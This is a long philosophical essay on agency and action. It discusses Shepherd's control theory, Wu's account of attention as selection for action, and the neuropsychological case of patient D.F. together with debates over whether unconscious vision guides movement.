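But suppose the wind has blown like this every afternoon for a month and will change next week. Robin nearly always succeeds at "shooting round the bend this month" but seldom at "shooting round the bend". His shot belongs to both types, so starting from the actual occasion does not tell us which to use. The best reply is probably that the weather fixes how likely the wind was to change during the shot, whatever anyone's interests are. Shepherd wants the set to include probabilities for how events might unfold, but he still needs a rule for how far from the actual shot to look, and he does not provide one.

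### What makes a plan-state the agent's own?

Shepherd grants that engineers and biologists can correctly attribute control to systems that are not agents, and to parts of agents. The early visual system plausibly controls its own processing, but the person does not control that processing. Control alone therefore can't distinguish a woman reaching for a lamp from her pupils widening in the dark. Shepherd's account needs the phrase "state of the agent" to draw that distinction, and he says he relies on an intuitive understanding of the phrase. Frankfurt left open the question of ownership for mechanisms, and the same question now arises for plans.

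Moving the question is still some progress. We can usually tell that a belief or fear is a person's own without first deciding which of their movements are actions, so the theory is not circular for people. It also gives definite answers in some puzzling cases. Brian O'Shaughnessy thought that idly moving one's toes while reading lies somewhere between intentional action and no action at all. Shepherd denies that there is any middle ground, and holds that the movement is an intentional action, though a trivial one, if it comes from an urge to relieve some vague unease, but not an action if it comes from noise in the motor cortex.

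He leaves it to science to decide whether low-level motor commands belong to a person's plan. But an experiment could show only that a motor command caused a twitch. We would also need a criterion for deciding whether the command was the person's own.

In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley defends the simpler view that action is movement that the mover controls, where "movement" includes mental changes. An intention can supply the aim, but so can a desire or a motor representation, so an action need not be intentional. It doesn't need feedback either, so a frog's snap at a fly counts as an action. The aim must explain the movement, though not always by causing it. For example, someone who aims to please God may please God simply by having that aim. In all these cases the agent succeeds by its own standards, whereas acid that erodes metal has no standards to meet.

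This view fits some everyday cases better than Shepherd's. Kelley can say that a woman who ducks is acting, but not intentionally, whereas Shepherd has to say that she formed a plan very quickly and acted on it intentionally. But Kelley's view still faces the difficulty about ownership. The widening of the woman's pupil also achieves something useful, and Kelley has to distinguish what she controls from what a part of her controls to explain why she isn't the one widening it.

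Without strictly defining agency, Shepherd describes an agent as a system to which standards of success apply and which can meet some of them. He imagines a system that can only move in one direction along a surface and needs to fall into small gaps. On rare occasions it does, but Shepherd thinks it does not even approach agency, because it moves blindly. Burge's paramecium comes closer, since it steers towards some things and away from others in ways that suit its needs.

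An animal that can perceive objects and represent goals sets some standards for itself, but it may meet them only in favourable conditions. In a well-known report, a digger wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to its burrow, inspects the inside, and then comes out to drag the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, however many times this happens. Shepherd notes that the wasp's behaviour may be more complicated than this. People also reason badly sometimes, and Shepherd thinks they deliberate as much as they do because of their limitations. An all-knowing and perfectly rational being would never need to deliberate, but it would still be an agent.

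One could build on this and say that a plan-state belongs to the agent when it helps the whole system, not just a part, meet its standards. Shepherd doesn't propose this, and the pupil would still be a problem, because its widening helps the whole person see. Also, a simple system's standards are the ones a biologist attributes to it in building a good model, and a biologist could attribute standards to an eye in the same way.

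### Does skill consist in knowledge?

A person can have excellent control and still lack skill. Fish, a basketball player, perfectly executes every move he plans, but his moves rarely help his team. Shepherd calls basketball an action domain. A domain has standards of success, restrictions on what people may do, and usually several goals, some more central than others. An agent is skilled in a domain if she succeeds often enough by its standards, and does so through her ability to form good plans and her control in carrying them out. A player can improve by achieving a goal more often, by achieving more of the domain's goals, or by succeeding in a wider range of circumstances. For example, a tennis player who excels only on clay could improve by learning to play well on other surfaces.

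The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson instead define skill as a disposition to form knowledge suited to guiding an action. On this view, a skilled boxer readily comes to know what he needs to know as the fight goes on. His skill is manifested directly in this knowledge and only indirectly in his punches. They suggest that a person becomes more skilled by acquiring such knowledge faster or by acquiring more of it. Shepherd objects that speed does not always help and that extra facts can be distracting, so becoming more skilled in this sense could make someone perform worse.

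Stanley and Williamson also deny that strength and speed are part of skill. Shepherd responds with the example of El Oso, an eight-foot boxer with slow hands and poor aim who has won all 57 of his fights by knockout. He counts El Oso as skilled, though most of that skill came without training. Ordinary usage seems to favor Stanley and Williamson. People would probably call El Oso unbeatable before they called him skilled, and Shepherd concedes that people tend to use "skill" for what someone has gained by training.

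Shepherd argues against a related view of Carlotta Pavese's by describing two sprinters, Dan and Dave, with the same training and the same beliefs about how to sprint. Dan runs 100 metres in 9.92 seconds and Dave takes 10.06. If they differ only in something like the elasticity of their calf muscles, knowledge can't explain why Dan can intentionally run at a speed Dave can't reach. This is a good argument that success depends on more than knowledge, but one can accept it and still say that Dan is faster than Dave without being more skilled.

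Harriet the high jumper is a better example, because her advantage comes from a defect in her perception rather than from her muscles. The bar seems higher to her than it is, so she jumps with more force and clears it more reliably than she otherwise would. Her success depends partly on a false belief, which can't be knowledge. Stanley and Williamson could answer that she does know how hard to push off. Shepherd agrees that many human skills depend on knowledge and denies only that all skill does.

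### The experience of acting

Shepherd's definitions of control, intentional action and skill do not mention experience. They concern what an agent represents, what its representations cause, and how often it succeeds. Pains might be plan-states, but only because they may represent something as to be done, so a pain that nobody felt, if there could be one, would qualify equally.

Experience becomes important in chapter 8, which is about how people know what they are doing. Shepherd, who has had Miller Fisher syndrome himself, describes a person going downstairs after a bout of it. The syndrome is a rare reaction to a virus, and it damages the nerves and causes weakness and poor balance. The person grips the rail and closely monitors each step. He knows that he is descending the stairs, not just that he is trying to. He couldn't have inferred this from his intention, because he wasn't sure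 he would succeed.

On Shepherd's account, a subpersonal process produces the experience of acting by combining perceptual information with information from the person's intention and perhaps from motor commands. This experience can be a source of knowledge, but he says that not every action involves it.

In an experiment by Anthony Marcel and colleagues, vibration at the elbow made participants feel that an arm was somewhere it was not. To achieve their goal, they had to move the arm in the opposite direction to the one they consciously intended. They did this correctly, and between 60% and 70% showed no awareness of having done so. Shepherd cautions that a strong belief about which way they were moving may have overridden whatever they felt in the arm. The experiment suggests that accurate control does not need an accurate experience of the movement. It doesn't show that anyone could act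 without any experience, because all the participants were conscious.

Chapter 8 also describes what Shepherd calls knowledgeable action, which is guided by the agent's knowledge of what they are doing and how to do it. It depends on controlled practical reasoning during the action. If the man's heel clips a stair, he may quickly consider gripping the rail harder, skipping the next step or sitting down, and choose whatever seems least risky.

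Experience may make a special contribution to such knowledge. In Katalin Farkas's example, a sailor knows through her sense of her own body how far she can lean out of a boat. Someone who pointed at her and said "one can lean out that much" would not have the knowledge needed to do it. Shepherd adds that experience presents some features of an action that matter for knowing about it in a way that nothing else can. This is the most important role he gives to experience, and it concerns how people know about their actions, not what makes them actions. The sailor's case does not fully support this claim, because it shows only that she needs information about her body from the inside, which a system might conceivably have without feeling anything.

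## Two objects, two responses: action as selection

Bill's success rate with darts measures how well he carries out his plan, but it doesn't explain why he is throwing at the board when he could be throwing at the clock or picking up his drink. Wayne Wu's theory of action starts from this question of why one action occurs and not another.

Suppose a football and a basketball are lying in front of a woman who can kick with either leg. Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action*, counts four possible actions, one for each combination of ball and leg. Each action pairs an input, her perception of one of the balls, with an output, the movement of a leg. She can perform only one of the four at a time, so she can act only if one pairing is selected. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem, or more generally a selection problem.

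In ordinary life there are far more possibilities. The woman sees the ball's colour and texture as well as its location, but only the location matters for the kick. Mental actions have the same structure, except that she selects among memories. To recall the capital of Germany, she has to use what she knows about Germany, not France.

Psychologists often say people need to select because their minds can process only a limited amount. Wu thinks people would need to select even without that limit, because a person who could process everything required for all four kicks still couldn't kick both balls with both legs at once.

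### The contrast with reflexes

Wu's blog post *Wu, Movements of the Mind. Post 1* offers readers the modest claim that most actions that interest philosophers solve selection problems. Wu also holds that every possible action must solve one, and he argues for this by contrasting actions with reflexes.

A creature might be able to respond to each stimulus in only one way, for example by pulling back when touched. In a passage that Shepherd quotes, Wu says that such creatures are "driven by what is essentially a reflex" and never act. If a response with no alternative is always a reflex, and no reflex is an action, then every action must have had an alternative. The alternative need not involve a second object. As Buehler reports in *A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'*, Wu allows for a case with one input and one output, provided the action "need not be done". For example, a woman with one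 ball and only one leg she can kick with can still choose not to kick it.

The first premise is weak because the creature's withdrawal also differs from a kick in other ways. Perhaps nothing adjusts the withdrawal once it has begun, or it serves no goal that the creature represents. Either might be the reason it is not an action.

Peacocke (2024), in *Problems for Selection Problems*, adds that Wu's argument does not even show that reflexes fail to solve selection problems. Suppose an itch on a dog's flank triggers a scratching reflex in one hind leg, just as a sharp stone triggers a reflex that pulls the same leg back. The leg can't do both, so only one response occurs. Neither response had to occur, which is all Wu requires in the single-ball case.

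Peacocke also objects that some intentional actions are causally necessitated. A hungry man who sees a sandwich may eat it intentionally even if earlier causes leave him nothing else he can do. Peacocke takes Wu's selection problems to be choices among causally possible alternatives, so on her reading he faces no such problem. Frankfurt would presumably agree with her, since he thought people could guide movements that they couldn't stop themselves from making.

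Wu had faced a similar question earlier, in the online discussion of Aaron Henry's critical paper *Attention as Selection for Action*, which shares its title with Wu's own work. He accepted that behaviour is a reflex if the agent really can't do otherwise, and provisionally took "can't do otherwise" to mean that the laws of nature rule out anything else. He suspected that such cases are uncommon, partly because the brain is so noisy. But it is strange for agency to depend on noise, since the kicking woman's kick would then become a reflex if her neurons were a little more reliable.

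A weaker sense of "possible" would serve Wu better. A chess program that always plays the same move in a given position still picks it from perhaps thirty legal moves. Likewise, kicking the basketball may be possible for the woman given her abilities and where the balls are, but not given her intention to kick the football as well. A causally necessitated action could then solve a selection problem, but so could the chess program, unless something else in the theory excludes it.

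### Bias, intention and attention

Wu, in *Précis of Movements of the Mind*, defines a bias as an internal factor that gives one possible action priority over others and, if the agent performs that action, explains why it occurred. Wu uses the word neutrally. An intention is one bias among many, and Wu suggests thinking of it as setting the weights in a neural network.

Invented numbers can illustrate how this might work. Suppose the basketball's bright colour adds 1 to any action directed at it, the woman's habit of using her right leg adds 2, and an intention to kick the football adds 5. She performs the action with the highest total.

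| Possible action | Colour | Habit | Total without the intention | Total with the intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, left leg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Football, right leg | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Basketball, left leg | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Basketball, right leg | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Her intention leads her to kick the football instead of the basketball. She kicks with her right leg out of habit, with or without the intention.

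Wu's real examples include the person who chairs the questions after an academic talk. Chairs tend to favour faculty over students without intending to, so some departments have a rule that students ask the first few questions. The rule gives the chair an intention that counteracts the older bias. Training also produces biases. *Wu, Movements of Mind. Post 2* describes a study of people searching an X-ray for anomalies. Those with no medical training looked at conspicuous but medically unimportant features, while the expert radiologist looked at the anomaly.

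Unlike Davidson, Wu regards an intention as part of an action, not its cause. He thinks it is a kind of working memory that keeps a plan available during the action and updates it as circumstances change. Someone who walks into a room and forgets why has lost the intention. This view helps fill the gap that Ferrero found in Davidson's early account, which did not require a reason to keep guiding the movement.

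For Wu, attention belongs to the input side of the pairing, and the woman attends to the football when she mentally selects it to guide her response. He takes the idea from the psychologists Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann. He thinks it fits what people ordinarily mean by attention, which William James described in 1890 as the mind's taking possession of one thing among several in order to deal with it. On this view, the woman is already attending to the ball once her perception of it is guiding her leg, so attending isn't an extra step before the kick.

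### Reaching for a glass

Wu finds a paradox in three claims that many people accept: intentional actions show control, they also show a great deal of automaticity, and control and automaticity exclude each other. Psychologists commonly assume the third claim, as when they divide mental processes into automatic and controlled ones.

A woman reaching for a glass seems to show both. She intends to reach for that glass, not the one beside it. But she doesn't intend to rotate her wrist by 40 degrees or to take 0.8 seconds. Her motor system sets these details.

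Wu's solution is to apply the two terms to features of an action at a particular time, instead of to the whole action. A feature is controlled if the action has it because the agent intends an action with that feature. Otherwise it is automatic. No feature can be both at once, but one reach can have features of each kind. The woman's choice of glass is controlled, and the angle of her wrist is automatic. If she notices that the glass is very full and decides to move slowly, the slowness becomes controlled too, but the exact duration of the movement remains automatic.

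In a comment on Wu's post, Dennis Polis preferred to separate an intentional decision from its automatic execution. That division doesn't fit the example of the full glass very well, because the slowness the agent intends is a feature of the execution. Wu's approach is closer to Davidson's idea that one event can be intentional under one description and not under another.

Wu's definition of automaticity covers too much. Suppose the woman's reach also frightens a cat. She didn't intend this, so it seems to count as automatic, just like the angle of her wrist. But her motor system adjusts the angle to suit the glass, whereas nothing in her regulates the effect on the cat. Wu could restrict automatic features to those that some bias explains, which would probably exclude the cat.

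### What the theory requires of the mind

The inputs to a selection problem must be states of the subject, such as perceptions, memories or emotions. Wu says that these states need not be conscious, and that this leaves room for unconscious action. He also denies that attention always involves phenomenal consciousness.

Some of his examples are weaker support for this than they may seem. At a party, a guest who is deep in conversation takes a glass of wine from a passing waiter. She doesn't notice that she is attending to the glass, but she may still consciously see it. Being unaware of one's attention is different from having no experience of its target. Better evidence comes from experiments that Buehler cites, in which people attended to stimuli that remained unconscious. He describes these cases as widely accepted, though open to dispute. (Wu himself has doubts about some of the introspective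 evidence for unconscious vision.)

Wu insists that the inputs must belong to the subject and not merely to one of her parts, although she need not experience them. To grasp a glass accurately, a woman needs more precise information about its width than her intention contains. If only some system inside her registers the width, Wu argues, then her own perceiving does not guide her grasp, and the theory has left her out of her own action. This is a good reason to think that some perception of hers must guide the grasp, but a weaker reason to think that she must perceive every detail her hand responds to. She could see where the glass is while a motor routine supplies the width.

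This requirement does more than the structure of the selection problem to exclude simple machines. A railway switch can send either of two trains down either of two tracks, which gives four pairings, and the position of a lever determines which one occurs. But a train arriving at a junction is not a perception of a train. Wu makes a similar point about a machine that sorts gum balls by size, which selects but neither attends nor acts intentionally.

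A sorting program is harder to exclude. It stores representations of the items on a list, compares them and moves one. A setting for ascending or descending order works rather like a bias. Wu can reply that these representations are not the perceptions or memories of any subject. That is probably true, but counting pairings doesn't establish it. His theory assumes that we know which things are psychological subjects, much as Shepherd's assumes that we know which plan-states are the agent's own.

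If the program has no intentions, requiring one would exclude it more firmly. However, Wu allows passive actions, in which something other than an intention determines the selection. So on his theory, a machine whose states really were its own perceptions and memories could act whether or not it felt anything.

### Is attention an action or a reflex?

Henry raises a dilemma about attention. If every action requires attention, and attending is an action, then attending requires an earlier act of attending, and so on without end. If attending is a reflex, the agent doesn't select anything, so on Wu's theory she doesn't act. Either way, action would be impossible.

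Wu replies that attention is part of an action, and so is neither an action itself nor a reflex. When the woman kicks the football, her attention is the visual state that guides her leg. She doesn't have to perform it first as a separate action, just as she doesn't have to perform the first half of the kick as a separate kick. This seems to answer the dilemma.

A similar reply may work against the regress that Peacocke finds in Wu's theory. Forming an intention solves one selection problem, but carrying it out requires solving others. After the woman decides to kick the football, she still has to use one leg or the other, at some speed, and hit some part of the ball. If each selection requires another, the kick never begins. But her habit of using her right leg can settle which leg she uses without her doing anything further.

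Wu makes a similar argument about a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise won't draw a conclusion until Achilles writes down the rule of inference as an extra premise, and then it demands another rule for using that premise. Wu answers that knowing a rule can bias which premises a reasoner attends to without itself being a premise. In the same way, a bias can settle a selection without being another thing to select.

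Henry also objects that people sometimes attend to something just for the sake of attending to it, and that attending then seems to be an action. Wu treats such attending as selecting an object one already perceives in order to sharpen or maintain one's perception of it. Experiments by Marisa Carrasco and colleagues suggest that attention can increase an object's apparent contrast.

Henry thinks this reverses cause and effect. He cites neurons in the visual system that respond strongly to one stimulus and weakly to another. When both stimuli fall within the region such a neuron covers, it fires at an intermediate rate. If the animal then attends to one of them in order to act on it, the neuron fires as though only that stimulus were present. According to the theory of biased competition, attention is the outcome of this competition between stimuli. Henry infers that attention partly consists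 in the changed perception and so can't cause the change.

Wu answers that there may be two changes. Selecting one object over another could come first, and the resulting state could then guide the sharpening of contrast. He thinks intention, not attention, biases the contest. Whether the brain works this way is an empirical question. If it doesn't, Henry's remedy is to say that attention guides other actions but not the action of attending. Wu would then have to give up his claim that attention is part of every action, but he could keep most of his account of the kick.

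### Attention without action, and selection without attention

Buehler's dilemma begins with attention that the person doesn't direct. While you are watching traffic, a bright advertisement flashes and captures your attention for an instant, though your eyes don't move. This is the same fast kind of shift as the macaque's towards a bright object, and it takes about 100 to 120 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for attention directed by a person's goals. You attended to the advertisement, but you don't seem to have selected it for any action.

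If Wu denies that you attended to the advertisement, he rejects a standard case of attention. If he says that you responded by thinking about it, remembering it or becoming conscious of it, he must always count these as responses, and his theory then implies that attention occurs almost everywhere. For example, the pattern of motion across a person's visual field helps to keep her balanced even when she pays no attention to it.

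Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, retreats to the claim that selecting something to guide a response is sufficient for attending to it. He no longer needs to find an action in every case of attention, so he avoids the problem of the advertisement. The problem about balance remains, but he can reply that the person is attending automatically without noticing. People move their eyes one to three times a second and are aware of very few of these movements, so Wu gives little weight to a person's impression that they are not attending.

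Buehler, in *Seeing Circles*, argues that cognitive science itself recognises selection without attention. He relies on an experiment by Joo and colleagues that used the attentional blink, in which spotting one target in a rapid series often makes people miss another soon afterwards. Participants could still judge which of two groups of circles had the larger average size, even under conditions that normally produce the blink. Wu replies that Joo and colleagues ruled out only focused attention, and that they said people do this task best with distributed attention. Wu seems right about the experiment, but his appeal to unnoticed attention makes his general claim hard to test, since he can redescribe almost any apparent counterexample this way.

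For a theory of action, whether solving a selection problem is enough for acting matters more than whether "attention" is the right word. Wu says in *Attention as Selection for Action* that solving one counts as action. But in one of Buehler's examples, a sound that a person isn't attending to makes her anxious. Her hearing the sound is a psychological state that might have led to a different response or to none. If her becoming anxious solves a selection problem, it should count as something she does, but it plainly seems to be something that happens to her. Wu could call it a passive action, but then his theory would no longer mark the contrast that Frankfurt wanted to explain.

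### Selection and control

Shepherd discusses Wu's theory as a rival solution to the problem of deviant causation. According to Wu, an agent exerts control when her action results from an intention that solves the selection problem. The intention does this by directing an "appropriate" coupling of input and output through attention. Shepherd objects that "appropriate" already means something like "not deviant". Attention can go wrong just as intention can, so appealing to attention doesn't explain what going right consists in.

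Mele's nervous philosopher intends to knock over a glass, and he may well be attending to it when his hand begins to shake and hits it. Wu can say that seeing the glass did not guide his hand. This is a sensible diagnosis, but it relies on a notion of guidance that Wu, in his early paper, admits he borrows from other philosophers and has yet to explain.

Shepherd also doubts that a link between intention and attention found in people will hold for every possible agent. He acknowledges that, unlike Wu, he is not trying to explain how human control works. Selection concerns which action occurs, and control in Shepherd's sense concerns how reliably the agent can carry it out. Bill makes the same selection on every throw, pairing the bullseye with his throwing arm, but his control is 0.18 in the pub and 0.04 in the noisy hall.

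The two theories can also disagree about a single action. Frankie intended to hit a home run and did. Wu writes in his blog post that a feature is controlled whenever it is part of the agent's intention, which implies that Frankie controlled the ball's going over the fence. Shepherd says he did not. Wu could reply that the ball cleared the fence by luck and not because Frankie intended it to, but Frankie's intention did help cause the swing that sent it there. To explain why that isn't enough, Wu would need something like Shepherd's comparison with all the other times Frankie might have swung.

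## Patient D.F.: acting on what one cannot report seeing

Wu's theory leaves room for actions guided by unconscious perception. The best-known evidence that such actions occur comes from a woman known as D.F. In 1988, when she was 34, carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed her while she was in the shower. When she came out of her coma, she could not recognise her husband or everyday objects by sight. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) explains that she could still see colours and textures fairly well, but could not tell a square block from an oblong one. This condition is called visual form agnosia. Yet when she reaches for the block, her thumb and finger open to suit its width.

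### The slot and the blocks

David Milner, Melvyn Goodale and their colleagues showed D.F. an upright disc with a large slot set at various angles. Her attempts to report the angle bore little or no relation to the real one. But when they asked her to post a card through the slot from arm's length, she had no difficulty. Milner (2017) reports in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* that videos showed her hand starting to turn the right way as soon as it set off, so she was not finding the angle by bumping the card against the disc.

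*A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them* (Goodale, Milner and colleagues, 1991) reports that D.F. also failed when she had to turn a card to match the slot while keeping her arm still. This suggests that her difficulty was not just in putting the angle into words.

They got a similar result with blocks that differed in width and length but had the same surface area. A person reaching for a block opens her thumb and finger wider than she needs to, and the gap is widest about three-quarters of the way there. This maximum gap increases with the width of the block. Researchers measure the relation as a slope, so a slope of 0.8 means that the hand opens 8 mm wider for a block that is 10 mm wider. When D.F. used her thumb and finger to show how wide a block looked, the slope was essentially zero, but when she picked the block up, her hand opened wider for wider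 blocks.

Early reports slightly exaggerated when they described her grasping as normal. Marc Himmelbach and colleagues compared her results with those of 20 new volunteers of her age. Her grip was within their range, but she was slightly worse at posting the card and placed her fingers less well on irregular, pebble-like shapes. Whitwell and colleagues combined several studies of the blocks and found that the slope for her grasps was modestly but reliably shallower than other people's. The gap between her grasping and her judgements was still far larger than in other people.

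### Two visual pathways

Milner and Goodale explain these results in terms of two pathways from the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain. The ventral stream runs to the temporal lobe and supports recognition, memory and conscious perception. The dorsal stream runs to the parietal lobe and guides movements as they happen. D.F. lost an area of the ventral stream that analyses shape, on both sides of her brain. When she grasps something, scans show strong activity in a dorsal area that healthy people also use for grasping.

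D.F.'s case alone can't rule out that grasping a block might just be easier than judging its width. Patients with damage to the parietal lobe help rule this out, because they can have the opposite problem. One such patient, R.V., could tell irregular flat shapes apart, but when she grasped them she placed her fingers so badly that they often slipped off. The contrast is imperfect because D.F. also has some dorsal damage and, like many parietal patients, reaches inaccurately for things at the edge of her view.

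The hypothesis also makes sense of D.F.'s failure to grasp accurately after a delay. When the experimenters showed her a block, took it away and asked her two seconds later to show how she would have picked it up, her grip no longer matched its width. Healthy people can still match the width after 30 seconds. D.F.'s memory is not the cause, because she opens her hand wider to mime picking up an orange than to mime picking up a strawberry. Milner proposes that the dorsal stream works only on what is currently in view, and that a delayed grasp has to draw on a stored perception, which D.F. never formed.

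People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex itself or to its inputs. They say they see nothing in part or all of their visual field, yet they can respond to things there. Wu's *Is Vision for Action Unconscious?* cites a 2008 study by Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues of a man known as T.N., who had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain. He walked down a cluttered corridor without his cane and avoided the obstacles, although he was not aware that anything was in his way. Unlike D.F., who sees the colour of the block she picks up, T.N. could report nothing about the obstacles. The visual signals guiding him probably reached the parietal lobe by a route that bypasses the primary visual cortex.

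### Touch, colour and hand-centred vision

In 2012 Thomas Schenk proposed that D.F. relies on touch. Each time she picks up a block, she feels how wide it is, and this might help her correct her grip on later trials. He had her reach for a block that she saw in a mirror, with nothing behind the mirror where the block appeared to be. Her grip no longer varied with the width of the block.

Milner and Goodale replied that reaching for something one cannot touch is only miming a grasp, which D.F. does badly anyway. They repeated the experiment with a real block behind the mirror that stayed the same width while the block she saw in the mirror varied. She therefore touched something at the end of every reach, but could not tell from touch whether her grip had been right. Her grip again matched the block she saw. In another experiment they let her pick up each block just after she had estimated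 its width, and her estimates did not improve. These results are strong evidence against Schenk's explanation, though they also show that her grasping depends on touching something at the end of the reach.

Another of Schenk's results is harder to explain with the two-pathway hypothesis. *Sharing the World* reports that D.F. did well when he asked her which of two dots was nearer to her finger, but badly when he asked which was nearer to a cross. Both questions are about what she perceives. What she has kept may therefore be information about where things are relative to her hand, and she can apparently report some of it. Schenk and Hesse (2017) nevertheless grant that Milner and Goodale's model explained the original findings well.

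The vision that D.F. can report also helps her. Her grasping gets worse when she has to use one eye or when prisms distort her perception of depth, whereas healthy people cope fairly well with both.

Lederer, Fimm and colleagues (2025), in *Differential affection of the visual information sub-streams*, found that colour helped a similar patient name and grasp objects. AC was a 29-year-old student when a cardiac arrest damaged his brain. He was asked to pick up and name 52 everyday objects, half in their natural colours and half painted matt black. He named all 26 coloured objects but only 4 of the 26 black ones, and the black paint impaired his grasping more than that of 11 healthy men. So grasping everyday objects may draw on colour as well as on the shape information that D.F. cannot report. But unlike D.F., AC could turn his hand to match the angle of a slot. His only brain MRI was also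 taken 18 days after the cardiac arrest, so the exact damage is uncertain.

### Wu's argument for zombie action

A zombie action is one that a conscious person guides using information they do not experience. In *The Case for Zombie Agency*, Wu argues that some of the visual states guiding everyday actions are unconscious, but he does not think the evidence shows that most of them are. A philosophical zombie, an imagined being that functions as we do but experiences nothing, could act only if every mental state that guides action could be unconscious.

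Wu begins with healthy people and the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a disc surrounded by large circles looks smaller than an identical disc surrounded by small ones. In a 1998 experiment by Angela Haffenden and Goodale, people opened their hands about equally wide to pick up either disc. But when they used their thumb and finger to show how big each disc looked, they showed the one surrounded by large circles as smaller. The lights went out as soon as the hand began to move, so people had to guide it using what they had seen beforehand.

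Suppose the state that guides the hand represents a disc as 30 mm across, while the person's experience represents it as 32 mm. If both states were conscious, the disc would look both sizes at once. Since it does not, Wu concludes that the state guiding the hand is unconscious. He makes the same argument about D.F. Her grasp depends on a state that represents the block as having a particular width, but she experiences it as coloured, textured and having no definite width. If both states were conscious, the block would look to her both to have and to lack a definite width.

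The argument seems weaker for D.F. than for the illusion. An experience can leave out a block's width without presenting the block as having no definite width. Someone who hears a stranger on the phone, for example, does not hear a person of no definite height. If D.F.'s experience of colour and texture leaves out the width, a conscious state that supplied the width would not contradict it. Wu would then have to rely on D.F.'s report that she cannot see the width.

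The illusion raises a measurement problem instead. In an earlier version of the experiment, it changed people's estimates by 2.5 mm and their grip by 1.6 mm. But Volker Franz and Karl Gegenfurtner point out that estimates also respond more strongly to real differences in size. For each extra millimetre of disc, people's estimates grow by about 1.6 mm and their grip by 0.82 mm. Dividing the illusion's effects by these figures gives about 1.6 mm for the estimates and 2.0 mm for the grip, so the illusion no longer seems to affect grip less. Goodale has answered that people still open their hands differently for two discs that look the same size but are not. Kozuch (2022), in *Conscious vision guides motor action—rarely*, adds that a 2018 experiment with a different illusion controlled for several other explanations and still found a gap. There is probably some real difference between the hand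 and the eye, but Wu's premise that the hand is unaffected is too strong.

### Mole: "to be acted on thus"

In *Embodied Demonstratives*, Mole explains how D.F. could be conscious of the slot's angle. A pianist who plays by ear may hear a chord as playable *thus*, and only the position of his fingers can specify what "thus" means. He may be unable to name the notes until he has played them and looked at his hand. Mole suggests that D.F. likewise sees the slot as something to be acted on *thus*. Her experience guides her hand but is of little use for anything else, so she cannot describe the angle or compare it with another.

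Wu objects that D.F.'s hand takes the right shape only during the reach, so an experience that depends on the gesture comes too late to explain how the hand got that shape. Mole answers that the pianist can hear how a chord is playable before he plays it. This is a good answer, and an experiment by Schenk and Milner gives it some support. D.F. could tell squares from rectangles better than chance when she was about to reach for them, even if she called out her answer before her hand moved. Wu thinks she may have been drawing on an experience of preparing to move, not a visual one. It makes no difference to Mole whether we call the experience visual, because a zombie action is supposed to lack any conscious guidance.

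But the comparison with the pianist fails when there is a delay. A pianist who hears a chord as playable in a certain way can surely still play it that way two seconds later, whereas D.F.'s grip no longer matches the block after that delay. She also could not match a card to the slot while keeping her arm still, although that requires much the same turn of the wrist. Mole could save his account by replying that she has the experience only while the slot is a target for action, but it is hard to see how anyone could then distinguish such an experience from unconscious guidance.

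Mole makes another point that does not depend on his account of D.F.'s experience. On the common-sense view, a person who picks up a disc is conscious of it, and her consciousness of it helps explain what she does. This view could be right even if most of the states involved in the movement were not conscious, because it does not imply that all of them are.

### Conscious vision in difficult movements

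Milner and Goodale accept that conscious vision helps a person plan an action, for example by identifying the handle of a hammer. They deny that it helps with programming the movement, such as setting how far the hand opens. In *Conscious Vision in Action*, Briscoe and Schwenkler (2015) say they think it sometimes helps with programming too, especially when a movement is unfamiliar or difficult.

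Their main evidence is a 1998 experiment in which Chris Dijkerman and colleagues asked D.F. to pick up discs by putting her thumb and fingers through holes in them. When a disc had three holes of the same colour, she opened her hand by about the same amount whether the holes for her thumb and forefinger were 41 or 81 mm apart, and she did not turn her hand to match the disc's angle. She also often put a finger in the wrong hole, which healthy people never did.

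| Disc | Wrong hole, all holes one colour | Wrong hole, holes in different colours |
|---|---|---|
| Three holes | 55.6% of trials | 33.8% |
| Two holes | 39.5% | 9.9% |

Dijkerman and colleagues proposed that the task requires a person to represent where the holes are relative to each other, and that the dorsal stream cannot do this alone. Briscoe and Schwenkler accept that this may explain why she chose the wrong holes. But they argue that opening the hand by the right amount requires only the position of each hole relative to the hand, as grasping a block by its edges does. They think the important difference is that putting fingers through holes requires conscious monitoring. Dijkerman's team had already remarked that the task feels unusually deliberate.

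This is good evidence that some movements need the ventral stream, but weaker evidence that they need experience, because D.F.'s injury removed both the analysis of shape and the experience of it. To show that the experience itself matters, one would have to compare her with somebody who had the same information about the holes but did not experience it.

Studies of illusions have the same limitation. Briscoe and Schwenkler point out that the hand follows the illusion when people move slowly, use an awkward grip or look with one eye. That suggests the hand uses the same information as conscious vision in these cases, but not that the person must experience that information for the hand to use it.

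Kozuch thinks that conscious vision rarely guides movement. D.F. and people looking at illusions can grasp things without experiencing the size that guides their hands, and he says it would be odd if everyone else grasped things differently. But D.F. may have less information to use. Healthy people can do without depth information that she needs, which suggests that they normally have several sources. Her success shows that a simple grasp is possible without the experience she lacks, but it doesn't show whether healthy people use that experience.

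### Wu changes his mind

In *Is Vision for Action Unconscious?*, Wu rejects the argument for zombie action that he had defended earlier. People usually call D.F.'s guidance unconscious because she says she cannot see the angle of the slot. But if Milner and Goodale are right, she makes such reports using her ventral stream, which is damaged. Her report can be accurate about what is missing there without being evidence about the dorsal stream, just as someone looking round the kitchen cannot tell whether her keys are on the dining-room table.

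Wu extends this argument to blindsight and to his own use of the illusion. He had assumed that people would notice if a disc looked two sizes at once, but they might not if the representation of one size was inaccessible to introspection.

According to Wu, the claim that a state nobody can report is not conscious is an assumption that no experiment has established. To test it, an experimenter would have to block all of a person's access to a state and then check whether the experience had gone, but checking requires access. Wu suggests taking seriously a different principle, that any visual state guiding an intentional action is conscious. On this principle, D.F. would experience the angle of the slot without being able to say so.

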